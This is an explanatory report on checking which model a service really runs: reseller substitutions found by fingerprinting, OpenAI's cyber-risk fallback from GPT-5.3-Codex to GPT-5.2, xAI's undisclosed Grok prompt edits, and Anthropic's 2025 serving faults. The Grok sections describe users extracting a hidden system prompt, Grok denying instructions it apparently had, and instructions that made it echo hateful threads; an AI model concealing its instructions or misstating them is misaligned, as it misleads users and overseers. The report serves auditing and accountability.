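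The GPT-5 endpoints at A and E are more puzzling. Both matched GLM-4-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, yet their AIME scores were only 2.2 to 7.8 points below the official GPT-5's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the advertised model on standard tests, but that is hard to accept here because the similarly small Qwen model did so badly on the same exam. The token counts also look wrong for a small chat model. On GPQA, the standard deviation of reply length was about 1,400 tokens for the two endpoints, 1,600 for the official GPT-5, and 66 for GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering.

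Like Parikh's method, LLMmap always names a model from its list. These two matches were poor, at distances of 20.9 and 23.5, compared with 13.1 for the official API. The endpoints may have served a strong model that wasn't on the list, or GPT-5 with an added prompt or changed settings. The resellers may also have sent different requests to different models. There is good evidence that these endpoints differed from OpenAI's, but not that they served GLM-4-9B.

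Five of the eleven mismatches don't look like a seller substituting a much cheaper model. A's GPT-4o-mini matched GPT-4o and H's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, the larger model in each pair. Gemini 2.0 Flash matched its successor at two services, and A's DeepSeek-Chat matched another DeepSeek release. LLMmap may have misidentified closely related models, or the resellers may have kept using old names after switching models. A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so it could have afforded the newer one. A customer who only wanted good answers might not mind such a switch, but a researcher who attributed the results to Gemini 2.0 Flash would have named the wrong model.

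The auditors call it a "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint is sold under one model's name but its fingerprint is consistent with another's. By their definition, the term describes the mismatch and does not establish intent. A reseller that buys from another reseller, for example, might not know what it is selling. The auditors also warn that a fingerprint match is evidence of which model is being served, but not proof. One of their summaries is worded more strongly, but the method supports only the cautious version.

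The auditors didn't contact the three services because they feared the services would change what they served, so there is no reply from them. The official developers gave what the auditors call "partial acknowledgment". The eleven mismatches have therefore been measured but not confirmed.

### The right fingerprint with the wrong answers

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its advertised name at all three resellers, yet it had the worst medical scores in the audit. On MedQA, which uses questions from the American medical licensing exam, it scored 83.8% through Google's API and about 37% at each reseller. On the legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 points lower at the resellers than through Google's API.

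Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the resellers ran the real model but turned off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. The fingerprint would still match after that change. But the audit's token counts don't fit the conjecture well. On GPQA, reply lengths varied at least as much at the three resellers as at Google, which suggests the model was still reasoning at length, at least on that exam.

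It would also be odd for three separate businesses to make the same cut and end up within a point of each other. A common supplier or a shared fault in gateway software seems more likely, though the auditors lacked the access to settle it. Either way, all three endpoints would have passed a check of the model's identity, even though more than half of their medical answers were wrong.

Across the 24 endpoints, the auditors found no significant relation between a reseller's price, relative to the official one, and its loss of accuracy. This agrees with the results for hosts of open-weight models, but 24 endpoints are too few to rule out a modest relation.

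### GPT-5.3-Codex and the fallback to GPT-5.2

A developer can also answer a request with a different model from the one the customer selected. On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its Codex programming agent. It was the first model the company classified as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could automate a cyberattack from start to finish, but added safeguards as a precaution.

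OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that look for signs of suspicious activity and send high-risk traffic to a fallback model, GPT-5.2, which is less capable at hacking. A programmer who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex could therefore keep working but get answers from the older model.

On February 12, a subscriber to OpenAI's Pro plan noticed that a different model was answering their Codex requests. In *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the forum Hacker News, the user wrote that Codex had worked normally in the morning but suddenly became much slower and felt different in the afternoon. The user turned on Codex's detailed logs and found a completed response whose model field read `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11`. The post linked to issue 11561 in Codex's public GitHub repository. A follow-up, apparently by the same user, reported that the switch had returned even though the user had verified their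 identity with OpenAI, which was supposed to restore access.

The slowness alone would have been poor evidence. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum with the same title as the launch post, one user estimated that the new model was three times slower than its predecessor and guessed that launch-day load was the cause. The model field was much better evidence, and anyone with client access could read it. OpenAI's documentation explains the cause, which confirms that the fallback exists. Only OpenAI's internal records could show why its classifiers flagged this particular account.

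### Was the fallback disclosed?

In the version of the launch post online in December 2026, OpenAI warned that it might automatically route "some requests" with elevated cyber risk to GPT-5.2. The post doesn't show whether that warning was there on February 5. If it was, the fallback was part of the advertised version, under the rule that a specific public notice takes precedence over a model's name.

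But the notice described a narrower fallback than the one OpenAI used. OpenAI wrote in its documentation that the checks applied to whole accounts, and that it planned to move to checking individual requests in most cases. A flagged customer could therefore get GPT-5.2 for work unrelated to security. Someone who had read only the launch post would not have expected that, so this part of the fallback does count as a divergence. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of the scheme through which customers could regain full access, was even vaguer, warning that the safeguards might affect developers who do security work without mentioning a change of model in that passage.

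The software gave most users no notice at first. When OpenAI wrote the documentation, only the latest alpha version of the Codex command-line program displayed a message about rerouting, and the company promised to add one to its other programs within days. A user in the forum thread quoted a similar promise without naming its source, though the wording reads like OpenAI's. The request logs did show which model had answered, as OpenAI pointed out, and the Hacker News user found out that way, but a customer has to suspect something before turning on detailed logs.

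Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (2026), a blog post for Codex users, reports that the programs were displaying notices by the end of April. One banner he quotes told users that their conversations had several flags for possible cybersecurity risk and that responses "may take longer". A user who saw only that banner would have expected a delay, not a different model. Vaughan also reports that the fallback applied to the later GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

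### How many users were flagged by mistake?

OpenAI expected the fallback to affect "a very small portion of traffic", and its documentation says legitimate work "may occasionally be flagged" but gives no figures. Users alleged a larger problem. In a Hacker News thread started by usefulposter, one commenter wrote that a bug had caused OpenAI to flag people wrongly and that the company seemed to have fixed it, but cited no statement from OpenAI about a bug.

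The complaints continued after February. Vaughan lists GitHub reports from people who were optimising a model for a programming competition, reworking a video downloader's interface, and doing other ordinary development. He quotes an OpenAI collaborator's reply to one report, which thanked the user and promised to use the case to tune the classifier. The reply in effect acknowledged individual mistakes. The number of reports can't be used to calculate an error rate, since people the classifier didn't reroute had nothing to report, and people it did reroute may not have noticed.

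A mistaken flag could be costly. These are some of the scores in OpenAI's own launch table, with each model at its highest reasoning setting:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 56.8% | 55.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77.3% | 62.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a computer) | 64.7% | 37.9% |
| Cybersecurity challenges | 77.6% | 67.7% |

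A rerouted customer would have gotten only slightly worse results on tasks like those in SWE-Bench Pro, but much worse results on the others. This may partly explain why some users noticed at once and others perhaps never did.

OpenAI handles the same risk differently for programmers who use its API. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its newer cyber models, describes no fallback. If the company's systems detect too much suspicious activity, it temporarily withdraws access and the request returns an error with the code `cyber_policy`. An error is more disruptive, because a program may stop in the middle of a job. But the customer knows immediately that something has happened, and no answer from a weaker model is recorded as the stronger model's. The error is clearly better for an experiment or a benchmark. A programmer doing routine work might reasonably prefer the fallback, as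 long as the software announces it.

### What the model field can prove

The log entry was such good evidence because OpenAI's software had recorded the name of the model that ran rather than the one the customer had requested. When that field is accurate, a customer can detect a substitution by sending one request and comparing the two names, without a trusted reference or statistics. Telling GPT-5.3-Codex from GPT-5.2 by their SWE-Bench Pro scores would require running about 27,000 tasks on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

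The model field doesn't prove which model answered when a reply comes through a reseller. The reply travels over two separately encrypted connections, one from OpenAI to the reseller and one from the reseller to the customer. The reseller decrypts the reply in between and can overwrite the model field, which is ordinary text. A reseller that never contacted OpenAI can also produce the whole reply itself and write `gpt-5` in the field. The customer's software will accept it because developers don't sign ordinary replies.

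A reseller's customer can learn almost nothing from seeing the advertised model name in a response. If 11 of 24 endpoints serve another model, as the fingerprints suggest, and all 24 return the advertised name, the chance that any one endpoint is false is 46% both before and after the customer checks the name. Even if one in ten of the false endpoints returned a different name, a match would lower the chance only to 43%. The "model verification passed" badges that Zhang and colleagues saw on some sellers' price pages are similarly weak evidence when the seller writes them.

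A mismatched name is far more informative than a matching one, because a dishonest seller has no reason to expose itself. But the customer should first check whether the unexpected name is the documented target of an alias.

Even an accurate model field gives only the model's name. It would not have revealed the 2025 error at Anthropic that sent some requests to servers set up for a longer context window, and it can't reveal a changed system prompt or a lower reasoning setting.

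### Asking the model what it is

Many users try to find out which model answered by asking it for its name. A model cannot look up its own identity, so it generates whatever name its training and current prompt make most likely.

The name a model gives for itself can easily be wrong even when the service is honest. Developers may choose a product's name after they have collected most of the training text, which mentions older models far more often than the new one. Other companies' chatbots also wrote some of that text, and a model trained on enough replies in which ChatGPT introduces itself may call itself ChatGPT. A developer can train the model to give the right name or put the name in the system prompt, but the second method may not help customers who use the API without a system prompt.

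A substituted model can also identify itself as the one requested. A reseller that answers GPT-5 requests with a cheaper model only needs to add a sentence to the system prompt saying that the model is GPT-5, made by OpenAI. Asking the model its name ten times doesn't help much, because all ten answers depend on the same prompt and training and would be consistent whether or not the model is GPT-5.

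An unexpected name is still a reason to investigate, as it was with the Maverick endpoint that Parikh matched to Gemma. The billed token counts supporting his match were useful because the host had apparently passed them on unaltered. A reseller trying to hide a substitution could have changed those too.

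## How did the undisclosed changes to Grok's instructions come to light?

A chatbot can often repeat its system prompt because the prompt is part of the text it processes before answering. In February 2025, users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, got it to print an instruction that xAI hadn't announced. Undisclosed instructions changed its answers again in May and July. Each time, users needed only text access to notice the change, and xAI confirmed it within a few days.

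### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released Grok 3 in the third week of February. Users soon found that it named Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, his social network, and that it put Donald Trump first when they asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty. According to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025), xAI quickly added an instruction that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases.

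Around February 23, users discovered another new instruction. One asked Grok to "print out all instructions" it followed when looking for the biggest disinformation spreader on X. eWeek reports that the reply listed rules the user hadn't written, including one to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user called Wyatt Walls posted screenshots of the line. In a post that Latin Times reproduced, he wrote that it belonged to the part of the prompt that returns search results.

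The instruction also appeared in the reasoning Grok displays before an answer when its "Think" setting is on. Users who asked about misinformation saw a note there that Grok had been explicitly instructed not to mention Trump or Musk. *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports that TechCrunch reproduced this once. By Sunday morning, February 23, Grok was naming Trump again.

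Prompt extraction, which means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, needs only text access, but a model can also make up plausible instructions. Repeating the request in fresh conversations is a useful check, because a real instruction should come back in the same words and an invented one usually won't. In Grok's case, the evidence was good even before xAI commented, because the line was unusually specific, it fitted a change in Grok's answers, and signs of it appeared in two kinds of output.

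Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the instruction the same day. He said an employee had pushed the change "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Fortune, 2025). He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture, that reviewers had missed the edit before a larger update, and that Musk wasn't involved. xAI is the only source for this account of the instruction's origin. An outsider would need the edit history and the company's internal messages to check who wrote the line and whether anyone had asked for it. xAI didn't say when the line was added, but it probably lasted less than a week because Grok 3 was so new.

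Babuschkin also presented the episode as a sign of openness, writing, "We do not protect our system prompts for a reason." But The Decoder points out that the prompt included an instruction never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this was only meant to keep the prompt out of ordinary answers. xAI wasn't yet publishing its prompts, so a user had to suspect something and ask.

### May: South Africa in replies about baseball

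At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on Wednesday, May 14, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that replies on X when a user tags it. That day the bot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers, in replies on unrelated subjects. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?*, a baseball podcast asked for Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok gave a figure for his season, then went straight to farm attacks and the song "Kill the Boer". Other users got similar replies after asking about a wrestling match or a photo of a dog.

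Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, first documented the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The replies stopped within hours, and someone deleted many of them. xAI said when the edit began but not when it ended. 404 Media reported that the replies continued all afternoon, so the edit was probably live for well over six hours.

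Users could see that something was wrong without a trusted reference or statistics, because the edit put South African politics into replies on all kinds of subjects, including baseball. If it had changed only replies to questions about South Africa, most users would never have seen it, and those who did might have taken the slant for the model's ordinary view. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* predicts that later interventions will be subtler and more relevant to the question.

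Two computer scientists correctly guessed the cause from the replies alone. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta told 404 Media that someone was probably adding text to the prompt, because a more careful change to the weights would affect only relevant questions and take much longer to make. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt but listed alternatives. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can make a model apply a new pattern too widely, and engineers can make a model keep returning to a topic by steering its internal activations. Either method could have produced off-topic replies, so the speed of the change was better evidence of a prompt edit than the replies' irrelevance.

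Many users asked Grok itself, and in one post it wrote that it was "instructed to accept white genocide as real". Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor, obtained what Grok presented as the verbatim instruction, which required it to reflect this view "even if the query is unrelated". But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok answered no when CNBC asked whether xAI had programmed it to promote the idea.

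These replies are weak evidence because they contradict each other and Grok could have assembled the "verbatim" text from other people's guesses. By then, many people on X were accusing xAI of tampering, and Grok can read posts on X. Landymore notes in *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* that Grok cited users' posts and news reports as proof that someone had interfered with it. The text may still be close to the truth, since it describes the replies well, but a good guess would also describe them well.

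Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, suggested that the instruction wasn't in Grok's system prompt. Several of Grok's replies referred to a "Post Analysis". Fraser speculated that a second model, hidden from users, wrote this analysis after searching the web and X, and that someone had given it the political instruction. In that case, even a perfect copy of Grok's system prompt would not have included the instruction.

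xAI responded late on Thursday, May 15. It confirmed an "unauthorized modification" to the reply bot's prompt, which "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". This fits an edit to the system prompt better than Fraser's account, although a company might loosely use the word "prompt" for either. xAI didn't name the editor or publish the inserted text. It wrote that the person had circumvented its review process, but heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* observes that the company didn't explain how this was possible or why nobody noticed at first.

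xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change a prompt without review, and set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock. Wiggers (2025) reports in *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'* that the company also promised a changelog. The first published prompts contained mostly technical instructions and nothing about South Africa, which was to be expected because xAI had already restored the earlier version.

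The published prompts did offer a possible explanation for another incident. On May 15, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, calling the sources "mainstream". The Decoder suspected this was a side effect of the previous day's edit, but xAI had not confirmed a link when The Decoder published its report. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a copy of an article in The Verge, notes that the published instructions told Grok it was "extremely skeptical". The ordinary prompt may have been enough to produce the answer without the edit. A researcher could test this by sending the same question many times through xAI's API, with and without that line.

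### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over the weekend the company added instructions to Grok's prompt, and this time people outside the company could read them. Grok was to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. Users soon accused the bot of a renewed shift to the right, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

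By Tuesday, July 8, the reply bot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes a thread in which the bot picked out a user's surname, Steinberg, and followed it with antisemitic stereotypes. NPR linked the behaviour to the weekend's edit. xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims on Tuesday.

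At the end of the week, xAI published its own explanation, which instead blamed an update to code "upstream" of the bot. According to the statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces, the update went live at about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7 and gave the model a set of deprecated instructions, meaning ones that xAI no longer intended to use. xAI switched the bot off at about 3:13 PM on July 8, so the instructions were live for a little over 16 hours. The company wrote that the underlying model was not at fault and that no other Grok service was affected.

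xAI found the cause through ablations, which are experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see whether the problem goes away. It blamed three of the added instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to pick up the tone of a post and reflect it in the reply. The last told it to write like a human and keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, the combination made the bot favour engagement over its values and adopt the attitude of whatever thread it was answering, including hateful ones. Only someone with internal access could have run these experiments on the real system, since the added text was not public.

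xAI wrote that its staff observed the bad replies on the morning of July 8. If so, the bot went on posting for at least three hours after they noticed. The monitoring that xAI had promised in May may have helped to detect the fault, but it didn't stop the bot quickly.

### Objections to xAI's account of July

On July 9, Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts* reports that the historian Angus Johnston rejected the idea that users had simply manipulated the bot, and called the explanations from Musk and xAI "easily falsified". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) also describes Nazi references that nobody had asked for. These references seriously weaken Musk's explanation and the claim that the bot echoed existing posts. They weaken xAI's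 overall account less, because an instruction to offend people can affect a reply even in a polite thread.

The published line about politically incorrect claims and the unpublished deprecated lines were both active for part of July 8 and encouraged similar behaviour, so their effects are hard to separate. xAI reported ablations only for the deprecated lines and didn't say whether those lines would have caused the same replies without the weekend's edit. If an archive of the bot's posts shows antisemitic replies before 11 PM on July 7, the upstream update can't be the whole explanation. Replaying the same threads through the API with each set of instructions, and then with both, would show how much each contributed.

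Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness that xAI blamed didn't appear in the history of the published prompts. xAI's account could still be true. The company called the instructions deprecated, so they may date from before it began publishing prompts in May, and another of the added lines described Grok as "extremely skeptical", as did the prompt published that month. But for 16 hours the bot ran on text that no reader of the repository could have seen.

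### Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions

xAI launched Grok 4 that same week. Users who read its displayed reasoning found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering a political question. *New Grok AI model surprises experts by checking Elon Musk's views*, a copy of an article in Ars Technica, describes a session in which a user asked about Israel and Palestine. Grok searched for Musk's posts on the conflict, then answered "Israel". Willison and two others saw similar searches, but another user found that Grok looked up its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine".

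AFP reported a test in which Grok consulted Musk's posts and its output included a denial that it had instructions to do so. The denial is weak evidence, but it is consistent with xAI's later account. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, xAI said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as xAI's product it should find out what the company or Musk had said. The displayed reasoning was good evidence that the searches took place, but it couldn't show whether they resulted from a hidden instruction, the model's training or its own inference.

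xAI responded by changing the prompt, and published the new text on GitHub. One line required answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. A separate edit told the model not to trust outside sources about its own identity. Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the web and found the "MechaHitler" meme. The earlier incident had become source material for the new model, even after xAI had deleted the instructions it blamed.

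### What publishing the prompts achieves

A public repository records who changed which line and when, at least for the text that the company puts there. This is much better than in February, when users had to extract a prompt and hope that the model had copied it correctly. Researchers can also use the repository to test old prompts. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, the newspaper ran past versions through xAI's API and asked questions from an ideology survey. By July 11, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions, mainly those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues.

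The Times also put the same questions to a business version of Grok that runs without xAI's editorial instructions, and its answers were much more neutral. If both versions use the same weights, the instructions must account for most of the difference. This comparison is a strong way to measure a prompt's effect, but it can't confirm that the prompt was in use on X at any particular time. For example, an attempt to recreate Grok's July 8 behavior from the published files would have omitted the lines that xAI blamed.

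The prompt xAI publishes can differ from the text Grok receives for several reasons. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts* describes the published files as templates, so software can fill in details or include optional passages before the text reaches the model. Other code can then add more text, as it did in July. Willison notes that xAI also updated the repository by hand, and recommends that the company publish each new prompt automatically when it goes live. Automatic updates would prevent forgotten uploads, but they would include text added by upstream code only if xAI published the final version that reaches the model.

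Publishing system prompts makes it harder to check the repository by prompt extraction, because a model that can search the web may return a copy of the published prompt. In July 2025, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive version, refused to show its system prompt. Willison later added that this might be a display bug, because the interface failed to render some of the tags in the prompt. Another user extracted a prompt, but Willison warned that Heavy might have found the regular Grok 4 prompt through a web search. An extracted prompt that differs from the published one is more informative than one that matches, provided the difference appears repeatedly.

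xAI doesn't seem to have kept the repository up well. A copy of xAI's GitHub page from late October 2025 gives September 2 as the date of the last update, although the company had updated its programming kit as recently as October 24. When SourcePulse checked at the end of May 2026, the last change was six months old, which puts it around late November 2025, and the site rated the project inactive. There is no sign of a later update, but the state of the repository in December 2026 is unconfirmed.

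In May 2025, The Verge named xAI and Anthropic as two of the few major companies that published their system prompts. In April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that did so for its chat products. Outsiders have gone back to extracting Grok's prompts, and *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of extracted prompts, includes some for Grok 4.2.

Publishing works better for software that runs on the user's own machine. Willison (2026) reports that xAI released the code for its coding agent, Grok Build, in July 2026 after users complained that the agent was uploading entire folders to the company's servers. A programmer can read that code, build it and run the result instead of xAI's copy. Programmers can't do the same with Grok's chat prompt, because it runs on xAI's servers.

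### Softer answers with the same prompt

After xAI removed the February instruction, Grok should have gone back to naming Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. In April 2025, however, The Decoder found that it no longer did. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both replied that the biggest source was hard to identify, even when the tester rephrased the question or followed up. xAI said the prompt hadn't changed, and the change in Grok's answers remains unexplained.

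TheWrap's *Grok Walks Back Talk That Elon Musk Is No. 1 Misinformation Spreader* describes a similar shift. On a Sunday, Grok named Musk when asked who the top misinformation spreader was, and TheWrap got the same result. By Monday, Grok was hedging and wrote that it had "recalibrated". This claim is not evidence of a technical change, because the model has no record of its own updates.

The Decoder suggested that xAI might have retrained the model or adjusted the probabilities of its output. There are other possibilities too, and each should leave different traces:

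| Explanation | What outsiders would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Chance, or a selection of striking screenshots | The same mix of blunt and cautious answers before and after |
| New instructions, in the prompt or upstream | Softer answers in the app, but not through the API without xAI's prompt |
| Different search results | Softer answers only when search is on, with different sources |
| Retrained weights | Softer answers through the API too, with search off |
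| A filter or adjusted output probabilities | Softer answers wherever xAI applies the control, so text alone may not separate it from new instructions or retraining |

Chance is the easiest explanation to rule out. If Grok named Musk in half its replies, ten replies in a row would leave him out by chance only about once in a thousand attempts. The Decoder doesn't say how many replies it collected, but two models answered consistently under several wordings, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

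Grok 2 and Grok 3 changed together, which is a better clue to the cause. Retraining would have meant adjusting each model separately, whereas a shared instruction, a filter or a change in search results could have affected both at once. Search is especially worth considering because the February incident produced a lot of news about Grok, Musk and misinformation, which Grok's searches may have returned. New instructions are still possible despite xAI's statement, since its staff might have checked only the main prompt and not the text that other code added.

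In *We're all trying to find the guy who did this*, DiResta argues that companies should disclose their prompts and any manual adjustments made after training. When someone asked xAI to be more open about such controls, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." xAI's deployment records from February to April 2025 could show the cause directly. Outsiders could narrow it down if someone had saved enough API replies from both months, with search on and off, but The Decoder's comparison used answers from the public chatbot.

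## Which serving bugs have developers confirmed, and how were they found?

Outsiders couldn't see the deployment records that might explain why Grok's answers softened in the spring of 2025. Anthropic disclosed far more about problems with its models later that year. In August, users began to complain that Claude models were giving worse answers, and on September 17 the company attributed the complaints to three separate faults in the systems that run the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives dates, percentages and extracts of code.

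Anthropic serves Claude through its own API and apps, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. It runs the models on Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The company aims for the same quality everywhere, but each fault affected only some models on some of these services.

| Fault | Models | Dates in 2025 | Services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Sonnet 4 | August 5 to September 4, when repairs began | Mostly Anthropic's own, slightly Bedrock and Vertex |
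| Output corruption | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25 to 28 | Anthropic's own |
| Output corruption | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Anthropic's own |
| Compiler fault | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | August 25 or 26 (the postmortem gives both) to September 4 for Haiku 3.5 and September 12 for Opus 3 | Anthropic's own |

### Short requests on long-context servers

In August 2025, Anthropic was preparing to let Sonnet 4 read up to a million tokens at once and had set up servers for this. From August 5, a routing error sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to those servers, and the replies were worse. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing (how requests are spread over the available servers) sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below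 0.0004% on Vertex.

These averages are a poor guide to any one person's experience, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky". Once a server has answered a request, follow-up messages are likely to go to the same server. Suppose 100 programmers send 100 requests each, and the router misdirects 0.8% of them, or 80 requests. If each request were misdirected independently, about 55 of the programmers would get at least one bad reply, and hardly anyone would get more than three. With very sticky routing, a single programmer could get all 80 and think the model had become much worse, while the other 99 saw nothing wrong.

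About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. That sounds far worse than 0.8%, but the 30% includes both people who got one bad reply in a thousand and people who lost a whole afternoon to a bad session. Anthropic did not publish the number of misrouted replies per conversation, which would distinguish these cases.

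Anthropic also didn't explain why these servers handled short requests badly. They may have used a common method of extending a model's context, rescaling how it encodes the positions of tokens, which can slightly worsen its performance on short texts. A user whose conversation was going badly would probably have done better to start a new one, since the router might then have picked the right server.

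### Thai greetings in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. A performance optimisation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find "สวัสดี", a Thai greeting, in the middle of the reply. Other replies contained Chinese characters or code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic rolled back the change on September 2 and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process.

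The company seems to have caught part of this fault earlier. Willison quotes a notice from Anthropic that a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs the models, had degraded Opus 4.1 from August 25, for 56.5 hours by his calculation. The notice listed lower intelligence, malformed responses and trouble with tool calls, and said Opus 4 had the same problem. The dates match those in the postmortem for output corruption in the Opus models. If both documents describe one fault, it continued to affect Sonnet 4 users for about five days after Anthropic had reversed it for Opus 4.1.

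A Thai word in an English answer is good evidence of a fault, even in a single reply and without a trusted reference to compare it with. But users could see only the text, so they couldn't tell where the word came from or that their request had gone to a TPU.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The compiler fault affected sampling. Before the sampler draws a token at random, two common rules remove most tokens that would be nonsense in context. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens from most to least probable until their total probability reaches a threshold p, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic. The sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 100%.

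Top-p sampling needs the tokens in order of probability. Claude is too large for one chip, so the probabilities are spread over many chips and sorting them takes time. Anthropic therefore used an approximate top-k operation, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but may get a few at the bottom of the list wrong. Those errors hardly matter, but an error at the top can ruin the answer, as the invented figures below show for a model continuing "7 × 8 =" with p set to 0.99. For simplicity, the last column keeps the same cut-off.

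| Next token | Model's probability | After top-p | After top-p, with the top token lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 96.0% | 96.8% | 0% |
| 54 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 50% |
| 63 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 25% |
| 48 | 0.8% | 0.8% | 25% |
| All others | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

The model is almost certain of the right answer and can't give it. At a temperature of 0, it would answer 54 every time.

Anthropic first noticed in December 2024 that its TPU software occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature 0. Engineers added a workaround for that case, and in August 2025 they traced the problem to a mismatch between number formats. The models compute token probabilities in BF16, a 16-bit format, but the TPU's vector processor natively uses FP32, a 32-bit format. By default, the XLA compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, may therefore convert some operations to FP32 to make them faster.

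As a result, steps that should have identified the same token as most probable ran at different precisions. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 44.12% and 44.09%. In FP32, the first ranks higher. BF16 holds only two or three significant digits and rounds both to 44.14%, so a step that uses BF16 may pick either. If two steps in the sampler pick different tokens, the most probable token can be dropped altogether.

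On August 26, Anthropic deployed a rewritten sampler that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. Removing it exposed a deeper error in the approximate top-k operation. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, that operation returned completely wrong results and dropped the most probable token.

The error was very hard to pin down because it came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The engineers eventually had a short program that gave the right result on a CPU and the wrong one on a TPU, and they shared it with the compiler engineers who had developed the algorithm. Anthropic then switched to an exact top-k operation, which took much less computation than it once had, and moved some other steps to FP32. It accepted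 what it calls a minor loss of efficiency. The fix also slightly changed which tokens pass the top-p threshold, and Anthropic warned that in rare cases customers might want to adjust their p setting.

Only the effect on Haiku 3.5 is confirmed. Anthropic rolled the change back for Opus 3 because users' complaints were consistent with the error. Its engineers could not reproduce the error on Sonnet 4 after a long investigation, but they rolled the change back for that model anyway.

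### Why did detection take weeks?

The routing error ran for 30 days before Anthropic deployed a fix. The company's benchmarks had not shown the decline users described, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that grades only the final answer does not detect mistakes the model corrects along the way.

Simple averaging would have hidden most of the rest. Anthropic did not say how much worse the misrouted replies were, but if they scored 20 points lower on a benchmark where Sonnet 4 normally scored 80%, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the average by 0.16 points. Detecting that reliably would take about a million answers from before the change and another million from after it. At the 16% peak, the average would fall by 3.2 points, and about 2,500 answers in each sample would be enough. Even then, the test requests would have to pass through the same router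 as customers' requests. Anthropic promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems, and gave the load-balancing error as an example of what they should catch.

The faults overlapped, which made complaints harder to interpret. In the last days of August, one Sonnet 4 user might be routed to a long-context server, another might get stray characters, and a third might see nothing wrong, so no single explanation fitted all the reports. Complaints rose sharply on August 29, but staff did not immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change, which had looked like routine maintenance.

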